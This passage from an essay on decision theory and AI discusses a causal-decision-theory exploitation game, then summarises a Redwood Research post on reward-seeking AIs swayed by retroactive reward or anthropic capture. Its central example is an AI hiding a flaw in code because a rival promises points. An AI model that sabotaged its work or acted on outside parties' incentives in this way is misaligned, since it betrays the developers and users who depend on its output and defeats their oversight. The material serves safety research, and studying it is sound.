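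One of his examples is a game that a CDT agent keeps playing and always loses. A predictor puts 3 dollars in the box it expects the agent to leave, and a 1 dollar loss in the box it expects the agent to take. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the money, it values each at 1 dollar. If it thinks one box is more likely to hold the money, it values that box at more than 1 dollar. Either way it plays, the predictor is right, and the agent loses a dollar.

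An agent that expected the game could rewrite itself beforehand, as a CDT agent would before a predictor examined it. But the weakness could survive if nothing in the agent's normal work drew attention to it. Casper judges decisions by what an agent would want to commit itself to beforehand, so a defender of CDT could deny that some of his examples, such as two-boxing, are weaknesses. The Kimi experiment modestly supports his hypothesis by showing that training can instil CDT attitudes, but it doesn't show that they would last in an AI able to redesign itself.

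### AIs that seek reward

In February 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*. A reward-seeker is an AI that aims for a high score from whatever process trains or grades it. Developers want it to respond only to the scores they set. The post is about whether others could influence it from a distance, either by rewarding it retroactively or through anthropic capture.

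With retroactive reward, someone promises to look up what the AI did and reinforce that behaviour later. Suppose an AI will get 1 point from its developer for writing sound code, and a rival promises it 5 points for hiding a flaw in the code. If the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival will obtain a copy of it and keep the promise, hiding the flaw has an expected reward of 1.5 points. A CDT agent that is certain it is real will hide the flaw, because its act today causes the later reward.

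For this to work, records of the AI's behaviour must survive, and the rival must get access to the AI or to a successor that the AI regards as itself. The AI must also care about points it receives much later and from someone else. If it valued the rival's points less than two-thirds as much as the developer's, it would write sound code.

In anthropic capture, a rival promises to run copies of an AI in situations that look like its present one, and to reward the copies that hide a flaw in their code. The rival doesn't need to reach the original AI. If the AI cares only about its own score, the promise can sway it only if it thinks it might be a copy. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the rival will run a million copies, each of which can earn 1 point. A thirder expects 1,000 copies for one original, so it hides the flaw. A halfer gives only about a 0.001 probability to being a copy, so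 it writes sound code.

The developer has an advantage if the AI often does the same work. If the AI faces 10,000 ordinary tasks that it can't tell apart from this one, the thirder's credence in being one of the rival's copies falls to 1,000/11,000, or 1 in 11, and the AI does better to write sound code. The rival could respond by promising more copies, as in Elga's brain race.

A developer has good reason not to want an AI that simulation threats or offers can influence. Its behaviour would depend on promises from people or AIs that the developer may know nothing about, including a future AI that has seized power. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem, because the AI could behave well until it was given a task that one of these parties cared about.

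But the survivors' offer works only on an AI that responds to distant incentives. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that humans could get an especially good bargain from an AI that wants only to survive or protect its reward signal, because it would have little use for an extra planet. If developers train an AI to care only about the reward for its current task, they protect it from distant rivals but also make it ignore the survivors' offer.

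They might do this without intending to. When Dhoot and colleagues trained their four models to avoid risk, all four also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.
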